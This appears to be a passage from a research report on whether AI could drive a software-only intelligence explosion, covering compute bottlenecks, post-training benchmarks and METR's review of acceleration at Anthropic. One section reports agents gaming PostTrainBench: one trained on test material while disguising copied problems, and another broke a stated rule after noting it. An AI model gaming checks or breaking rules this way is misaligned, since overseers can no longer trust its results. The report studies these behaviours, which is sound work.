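Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ using data from AI companies. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they collected or guessed the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of chips and research compute.

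The method assumes that a company buys its research at the lowest possible cost, so it shifts towards whichever input has become relatively cheaper. The size of the shift reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If the company then uses twice as much compute per employee, σ is 1 and it still splits its spending between compute and wages in the same proportions. If it uses six times as much, σ is about 2.6. If compute per employee doesn't change, σ is 0.

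Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of research spending grew. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of calculations, they estimated a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that estimate, researchers can readily replace chips, and compute does not cap research progress.

Their alternative version counts experiments instead of calculations. It supposes that a test is informative only if its size keeps up with the company's largest training runs. The number of such tests is

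N = x × K / T

where T is the compute used for frontier training and x is how many times smaller than a frontier run a test can be. If a company has as much compute for research as for frontier training, and a test at a thousandth of frontier scale is good enough, it can run 1,000 tests.

Frontier runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of one of these tests rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their research money on compute, which suggests that they had no substitute for it. In this version σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra tests.

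The same payroll and chip data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments must grow with the frontier. Which conclusion is right matters a great deal for the growth equation. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for explosive growth in three cases, translated below into the exponents used earlier.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth on fixed chips |
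|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ exactly 1 | r × (1 − α) above 1 |
| σ below 1 | β below 0 |

With σ at 1 and equal weights, r has to exceed 2 for an explosion. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, r has to exceed 3, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their historical estimates by three. Davidson considers the returns high enough for an explosion even at a σ of 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and then a fixed human staff could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

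### Twenty-seven observations

The two estimates stay far apart when Whitfill and Wu leave out 2024, when AI might already have helped with research, or use only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But the estimate based on plain calculations falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate chip prices differently. Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling, though with equal weights that ceiling would be more than 300-fold.

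They do not settle on either version. The one based on plain calculations has better data, but adding the size of frontier training runs to the regression changed σ enormously, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

The version based on frontier experiments has the weakest data. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-scale tests is constant, apart from any change in x. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

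Later figures look very different. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. At OpenAI, everything else cost about nine times as much as the final runs. The categories are not quite the same, because "everything else" includes making synthetic data and training unreleased models. An error of the same proportion in every year would also leave σ unchanged, because it would only change the constant. The estimate could be biased if the ratio drifted between 2014 and 2024, but a single figure for each company cannot show whether it did.

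The pay data are also weak. Company accounts cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI only from 2016 to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu filled most of the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. If company shares became a larger part of pay as AI boomed, the true cost of a researcher rose faster than the data show. Public rental prices may also differ from what a company pays for chips through a partnership with a cloud provider. The headcounts include staff who do no research.

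Applying any of these numbers to an automated company requires a bigger extrapolation. Davidson notes that studies of this kind typically observe a roughly twofold change in labour relative to capital, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. The formula can give odd results that far outside the observed range. For example, with a σ of 2.58 and equal weights, it implies that a company with no research compute would still progress at about a third of today's pace.

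Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive. As a cheap substitute for a randomised trial, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. A company could also run the trial with AI agents instead of human staff.

### How much a burst could achieve under a ceiling

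With a 30-fold ceiling, a year's progress would still take only about 12 days, so the ceiling may seem a weak objection. Davidson finds a much lower ceiling hard to believe, because unlimited researchers could tune every part of the training process, design much better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Few comparable savings are possible in a washing-machine factory. But Davidson grants that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

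Progress would slow from this ceiling, however, because ideas would still get harder to find. Suppose software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at today's pace, and unlimited labour raises that pace 32-fold overnight. If β is 1, close to the historical average in the 17-month example, efficiency doubles about 2.6 times in the first month, nearly a year's progress at today's pace, but less than once in the second. After a year it has doubled about six times, compared with 2.7 times at today's pace.

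If β is 0.5, there are 3.6 doublings in the first month and about ten in the year. The size of the burst depends heavily on β, which the historical data leave very uncertain. Davidson's definition of an explosion requires much more growth, at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. With a 32-fold ceiling, β would have to be below about 0.23 for that to happen. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of such an explosion despite compute bottlenecks, an estimate that allows for a higher ceiling or none.

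### Whether today's mix is balanced

The 32-fold figure also assumes that labour and compute have equal weight at today's mix. If companies minimise their costs, compute's weight, α, equals its share of research spending. With ρ still at −0.2, the ceiling is about 240-fold if that share is a third, 32-fold if it is a half, and 7.6-fold if it is two-thirds, which was Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI.

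A company's spending may be a poor guide to what it needs, though. Chips are easier to buy in bulk than good researchers are to hire, so a company could have too few people for its chips, and extra labour would then be worth more than its share of the budget suggests. A guess in METR (2026), a note on productivity at Anthropic, gives this some support. METR's guess is that overall research output doubles when researchers can do about 3.5 times as much. If σ is near 1, this gives labour a weight of about 0.55.

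A sceptic can answer that companies under intense competition have strong reasons to correct an obvious imbalance in their spending. Cunningham and colleagues note that even where companies fail to minimise costs, their spending shows what they believe an extra researcher or chip is worth. Automated researchers also run on chips, so if the stock of chips is fixed, running more of these researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. According to the same paper, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

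The mix of inputs could matter less over time. Studies that follow an economy for longer tend to find a higher σ, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that producers gradually invent methods suited to their abundant inputs. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks instead of decades. He is assuming that they can work out the new methods mostly by thinking, but the objection is that AI researchers have to run experiments.

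### Cheaper experiments and a moving frontier

Davidson's most consequential reply is that research needs chips only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software therefore increases both inputs in the formula. Doubling both inputs doubles research output whatever the value of σ, so the ceiling disappears and an explosion again requires r to be above 1.

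The reply works only if experiments on models of a given ability remain useful. Chan and colleagues observe that greater efficiency reduces the compute needed for research and for training by the same proportion. Suppose a company can run 100 tests, each a hundredth the size of its largest training run. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it could run 200 tests at the old level of ability. But if it has to test ideas at a hundredth of the scale of its new frontier model, it can still run only 100. They conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but they consider it unclear whether experiments do.

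Davidson replies to this objection that if near-frontier experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed over the previous decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet Davidson sees no sign of a slowdown. A sceptic can partly answer that other changes could have hidden a slowdown, since the number of researchers was growing and advances such as the transformer brought larger gains as training runs grew. Those added gains would end if the stock of chips were fixed.

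A company could also stop improving its best models for a while and use each efficiency gain to reduce the compute that models of the same ability need. It could then run a larger workforce and more experiments, and return to building better models later. The workforce would not become more intelligent during this period, and the company would eventually have to test its ideas at full scale.

### Choosing better experiments

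Payroll data treat all researchers as equally able, so they are of little use for predicting the effect of a workforce that gets smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best rather than its median. The interviewees in Forethought's earlier study disagreed about how much choosing experiments better could add. One thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI might learn to pick more of those. Another replied that people already choose well, and noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do.

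*TasteVal* (2026) measures this skill directly, by expressing an AI researcher's choice of experiments as a multiplier on compute. Across four settings, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 rose as the model did more thinking. One of these settings made the model keep working while its experiments ran. Proponents expect this kind of substitution. But thinking also uses chips, and results from four settings of one model cannot show whether the multiplier keeps rising when labour grows a thousandfold.

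Compute may not be the scarce input for weaker research agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight projects on more powerful chips and reports that an automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The agents were designing poor experiments, which faster chips could not fix. An agent that designed good experiments might soon need more chips.

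Competition between companies offers a rough test of whether talent can make up for a shortage of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot close the gap through cleverness, even if they also copy their rivals. Scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips. But rich companies also attract talent, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of chips from that of people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek. The comparison also cannot show the effect of having a thousand times as many researchers as rivals, because no company has yet had that many.

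### Learning from small tests

If researchers could predict large-scale results from tiny experiments, they could do much more research with a fixed stock of chips. Small experiments are already routine, and Forethought's interviewees said that they are usually limited more by the time needed to code them than by compute. Automated researchers could therefore run many more. One interviewee warned that some techniques work only at scale, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works well on GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-2.

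*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance, extend to very small models, but only if researchers tune each model fully. It offers a method for dividing a compute budget among runs of different sizes to minimise prediction error at the target scale. The approach already suits work on model design, but it is much less reliable for work on training data, where researchers lack a dependable small-scale measure of how the finished model will perform.

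Better extrapolation raises x in the formula for the number of tests. A one-time improvement, even a very large one, gives a company more tests but does not change σ or the condition for an explosion. If σ is close to zero, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller tests as their numbers grew. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve extrapolation, but nobody has shown by how much.

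Davidson's last reply is that AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them needs to avoid the compute bottleneck. The production function treats compute as an input to all research, but better scaffolding or fine-tuning might need few large experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning uses a small fraction of a company's compute and is limited more by talent than by chips, so a large AI workforce could produce many specialised models. To sustain an intelligence explosion, these methods would have to keep producing better AI researchers after the easiest improvements had been made.

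## Tests of improvement without a new pretraining run

Developers already improve finished models without a new pretraining run. A software-only loop could use the same methods to avoid long training runs, provided the gains make AI better at research. The table lists five of these methods.

| Method | When research can use the gain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffolding, such as tools and instructions | Minutes to days | The abilities of the unchanged model |
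| More computation per answer | At once | Fewer copies can run on the same chips |
| Cheaper inference (running the model with less compute) | Once the new code passes its tests | The top speed of the chips and the least computation the task needs |
| Post-training | Hours for a small model, longer for a large one | Good examples, or tasks with checkable answers |
| Synthetic data (training data written by AI) | After the next round of training | The quality of the model and of the checks on its output |

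These methods can build on one another. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each programming problem of a certain type in one attempt. If it makes ten independent attempts at each problem and an automatic test picks out any correct program, it solves 97% of them. The gain is immediate, but each problem takes ten times as much compute, so the same chips can run only a tenth as many AI researchers. If the developer then trains the model on its correct programs, it may solve more problems on the first attempt, which would free chips to run more AI researchers.

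### Gains expressed as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of ways to improve a model without a new pretraining run, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have raised a model's score by the same amount. If a web browser helps a model as much as five times the training compute would, its "compute-equivalent gain" is 5. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

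Four fivefold gains would multiply to 625, more than the 500-fold rise in efficiency in the 17-month example. In practice, techniques often correct the same mistakes, so their combined gain is likely to be smaller. They also help with different tasks. For example, a better web browser does little to improve a model's arithmetic. The survey compared published results without running new experiments, so it did not test how well the gains combine.

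### Can AI agents post-train other models?

People had devised nearly all of these techniques as of 2023. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do post-training themselves. Each agent gets a small pretrained model and has ten hours, one H100 chip and internet access to improve the model's score on a given test. It has to find or write the training data, choose a method and write all the code. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The benchmark pairs each of four models with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations, and the overall score gives more weight to tests on which the developers' own post-training had produced smaller gains.

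In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a 4-billion-parameter Google model to write short programs. The model scored zero at the start. The first training run used about 203,000 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, with 38% of the work done. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a problem with a missing file, and the model scored 29%. A last run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37%. Running the agent itself cost $4.62.

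The models score 7.5% before post-training, and the versions their developers post-trained score 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, raised the average to 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% about six months later. The best agent in the later conference version of *PostTrainBench* scored 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that by November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2% in OpenAI's coding tool, and a system built around the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had reached 39.0%.

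Much of this rise came from simple corrections. The untrained models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, and showing them a few worked examples raises their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought approaching 50% would probably take reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model, or new methods. The 39% result is therefore only a little above the level they expected agents to reach fairly easily.

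The average also hides large differences between tests, as the results for the GLM-5.2 system show.

| Test | Before post-training | After post-training by the agents | Developers' own versions | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software functions | 1.5 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 108% |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 78.5 | 87.0 | 87% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 | 84% |
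| Short programs | 12.8 | 59.0 | 71.5 | 79% |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 30.9 | 43.3 | 63% |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 34.7 | 70.2 | 49% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 11.4 | 29.2 | 35% |

The agents did best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and worse on health advice and creative writing, which another AI model grades. Competition mathematics is the exception, because its answers are easy to check but hard for a small model to find. The science result is less impressive than it looks, since random guessing would score 25%.

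The comparison with the developers' versions gives each side an advantage. Official post-training can take thousands of chip-hours, while each agent had ten hours. But each agent only had to prepare a model for one test, whereas official post-training has to produce a general assistant.

Fewer tests have used larger models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that, given a brief prompt, Sol chose a training configuration and chips for Luna and ran the post-training script. Running a company's training script is easier than inventing a better way to train. A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* describes automated post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model, though with only one model and one test. The same system has post-trained models of 120 billion and 550 billion parameters from start to finish, but no public human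 results exist at those sizes for comparison.

### Improving the agents that do the post-training

For the loop to continue, AI also has to get better at improving AI. In two experiments from November 2026, an agent became better at post-training without any new pretraining.

*TrainExplorer* changed only the scaffolding, which raised GLM-5.2's score on PostTrainBench from 31.7% in Claude Code, a general coding tool, to 39.0%. The researchers had noticed that agents tend to stick with their first training method and change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what helped. Their scaffold supplies a library of more than 300 research papers and lets the agent change only one component per experiment. With it, the agent switched strategy 37.5% of the time, up from 9.5%. On one of the four small models, removing the planning stage lowered the score from 37.8% to 32.5%, and removing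 the one-change rule lowered it to 34.2%.

A developer could use such a scaffold as soon as it was ready. But people designed this one, and switching scaffolds does not always help. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Claude Code and an open-source alternative, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's tool and only 7.7% in the open-source one.

The other experiment, in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), changed the model. The researchers turned datasets from research papers and an evaluation platform into 281 practice tasks and recorded stronger models working on them. They then fine-tuned an open model with 35 billion parameters on 324 successful sessions. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% in the same set-up.

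The fine-tuned model had learned practical habits, such as studying failed answers before changing the training data and making sure a model learns when to stop writing. These habits let it improve smaller models, but Gao and colleagues did not have it train its own successor. The fine-tuned model had also learned from stronger models. A company with the best model in the world has no stronger one to learn from, so it would have to find new methods through its own experiments.

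### Faster code and more copies

Faster code can help a self-improvement loop without making the model more capable. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The agent sped up a kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chip, by an average of 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

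From those figures, the kernel must have taken only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in the 17-month example, a 1% gain is about two days of ordinary progress. AlphaEvolve may have contributed more by saving engineering time, because it cut this kind of optimisation from months to days. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that the feedback loop for improving AlphaEvolve took months.

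Newer models are still getting better at writing kernels. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra performs strongly at writing them for the company's own hardware. In the test, the code must be correct and run faster than a baseline, and shortcuts such as moving the calculation to another processor don't count.

When inference takes less compute, the same chips can run more AI researchers. Customers have seen the cost of inference fall quickly. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 58 of 63 runs on a set of programming tasks for $75, while Claude Fable 5 had completed 57 for $146. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of its mid-sized Terra model as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost.

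These prices are an unreliable measure of progress on fixed hardware, because they also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profits. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. The decline was about threefold a year when they adjusted for falling hardware prices and compared only open models, where competition keeps profits low. At that rate, a company with no new chips could run three times as many AI workers of the same ability after one year, and nine times as many after two. But some of these savings come from newly pretrained models, so they would arrive more slowly if developers could only improve existing ones.

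Token use is another measure that does not depend on chip prices. In OpenAI's report on Astra, the security company Irregular estimated that, at the same price per token, each of Astra's successful solutions to its hacking challenges cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. In a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), Astra solved 99% of the problems and Sol 69%. Astra used about a quarter as many tokens as Sol, so it used about a sixth as many per solved problem.

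If the same threefold saving applied to AI research, the earlier estimate of 20 million researcher-equivalents at OpenAI would rise to 60 million on the same chips. But a larger model uses more computation per token. If each Astra token took three times as much as a Sol token, the saving would disappear.

### How much a fixed model can still gain

The agents on PostTrainBench could have improved the small models further, since the developers raised the same models' score to 51.1%. Some agents stopped long before their ten hours were up. Opus 4.5 made little progress after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the end. The developers' versions could also have been better, because the agents beat them at using software functions.

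Reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, has a clearer limit. It strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, so the model has to succeed sometimes. If a model makes 64 attempts at a problem, with a 1% chance of success each time, it has a 47% chance of producing at least one correct answer to learn from. With a 0.1% chance each time, that falls to about 6%. More attempts would help, but they use more compute. Developers can also start with easier problems, which may raise the success rate on harder ones.

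Gao and colleagues ran into this limit. Their practice tasks included many difficult math problems, but the recorded agents rarely improved a model on them. The team trained only on sessions that led to an improvement, so the training data included few sessions on difficult math, and the fine-tuned model was weak at preparing other models for competition mathematics. A stronger pretrained model would have produced more successful sessions to train on.

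Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, but they consider it unclear how far this can go. An experiment could start with one pretrained model, have it post-train a copy of itself, and let each improved copy post-train the next. If the gains shrank quickly with each round, continuing the loop would require new pretraining. PostTrainBench measures only one round, and its agents post-train models much weaker than themselves.

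### Replacing human text

Even an improvement loop without new pretraining needs data to learn from. The supply of human text is not keeping up with demand, and human examples become less useful as AI improves. Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to demonstrate superhuman performance on a task.

In mathematics and programming, developers increasingly let models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass a check. The check adds information the model lacked about which attempts were right. Without it, a model trained on its own output would learn its mistakes too.

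The experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how much selection matters. They used one filter to remove recorded sessions with bad working habits and another to remove sessions that had not improved the model being trained. On a shorter version of PostTrainBench, where 100 means matching the developers' own versions, the 35-billion-parameter model scored 5.8 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 30.7 with only the habits filter, 26.1 with only the results filter, and 53.3 with both.

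This only partly replaces human text. The practice tasks came largely from human research, and the fine-tuned model had already been pretrained. Gao and colleagues also treated it as a fault when an agent relied on synthetic data for more than 90% of a training set. Synthetic data and automatic checks have so far added skills to models that had already learned language and general knowledge from people.

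Agents can also raise their scores on automatic checks by cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the first PostTrainBench results, but an AI judge flagged 12 of its 84 runs for using test material in training. In one case, the agent had renamed functions in a way that disguised copied test problems. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules barred it from generating training data with OpenAI's models, but did so several hours later, after other approaches had failed. PostTrainBench gives flagged runs the untrained model's score. If a company used each model to train the next, undetected cheating could make scores rise from model to model with little improvement in ability.

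### Why AI research is easier to check than biology

AI research suits this kind of learning because much of it happens on computers and gives numerical results. An agent can find out within minutes whether a kernel runs faster and produces the right output, and within hours whether a small model has improved. Chan and colleagues add that agents can identify which changes speed up their own progress. In biology, researchers may have to make and test a proposed molecule in a laboratory, where results are slower, more expensive and less consistent.

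Software can predict the result of a biology experiment, but a model scored this way may learn to score well without getting better at the task. OpenAI used to ask its models to design DNA sequences that bind to certain proteins, and another AI system predicted how well each design would work. OpenAI retired the test after evaluating Astra, partly because a higher score might mean only that a model had learned to reproduce the predictor's mistakes. It now wants to rely more on data from real experiments.

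Astra's own results show this difference, but they are mixed. On the DNA test, it beat a standard design program 11.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol at 13.7%. When rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Although the models are biological, the task is largely AI research, and a computer can check the results. But Astra also got the highest score that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had recorded on one of its tests of biological knowledge, so progress in biology does not always depend on such checks.

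Some questions in AI research take almost as long to answer as those in biology, such as whether a pretraining data change that helps a small model will also help a large one. Automatic feedback is therefore most available for work on faster code, better scaffolding and short post-training runs, and least available for decisions that shape the next pretrained model.

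## What has been observed inside AI companies

Experiments on post-training or research judgement isolate one part of the feedback loop. Inside an AI company, all the parts run at once, while people choose the projects and new chips keep arriving. Company records can therefore show whether research is speeding up overall, but are much less useful for explaining why.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

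The most detailed outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw results for unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

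METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative ways of analysing the data, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

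Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone also fit a single jump in capability, with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. Including the newest internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The distinction matters for the hypothesis because a single jump would look more like a burst than the start of a lasting acceleration.

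The index covers well-specified tasks, the kind AI developers can most easily train for. METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further gains.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the conclusion. The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, though, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were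 also unsure how to interpret it.

METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### How much of the acceleration AI explains

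METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

AI has had this effect while still depending on people. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on the hypothesis, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. It also concerns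 a company that is still buying chips, so it does not show whether software improvements alone could sustain the acceleration.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have multiplied the researchers' work by much more than two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this multiplier by working backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

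The calculation divides capability growth between two sources, better software and more training compute. If software used to supply half of the growth, and total growth doubles while compute contributes the same amount as before, software has to contribute three times as much. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to contribute two and a half times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up.

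Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in software progress, so a two- to threefold speedup requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra ultimately guesses that AI now lets Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold.

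Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips. The objection uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute only follows its old trend, AI has to multiply labour by about 3.5 to double the pace. If compute rises above that trend by the same factor as labour, doubling both is enough. Labour then accounts for 55% of the change on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

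METR's finding about training compute does not resolve this objection, because a company can expand the compute it uses for experiments faster than the compute it uses for training runs. Tadepalli's smaller share is the relevant one for the software-only hypothesis, since a company with a fixed stock of chips could not have bought the extra ones. Outside that hypothesis, one could still credit AI for the extra chips, because AI made them worth buying.

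### Anthropic's August risk report

Three months earlier, in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had estimated that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with the automation of research as a plausible cause.

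METR read the private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A measurement with a confidence interval as wide as METR's own could not distinguish 1.97 from 2.

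METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads the policy and METR's assessment as implying that Anthropic had already met it.

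METR (2026) had been harsher about an earlier edition, the February 2026 report, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. Part of that case was a survey of staff about how they used the company's model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. METR also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

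### What the companies count

AI companies publish more data about activity than about progress. Tom's Hardware reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

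By Anthropic's count, the share of work that Claude does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This figure is more telling because it comes closer to the share of tasks that AI has taken over. The two still differ, because someone has to supervise the work, and the quarter that Claude has taken on may well be the easiest.

OpenAI published a similar account in September 2026. It announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, coding agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher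 was using more than $600 of model output a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

These numbers measure how long the agents run, so an agent that takes eight hours to do a one-hour job for a person adds eight hours to the total. OpenAI's data on success are more informative. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January across several levels of difficulty, as judged by another AI system. But a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

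The average number of experiments among researchers who ran any also reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly over the same period, so the record could reflect better agents, more compute or both.

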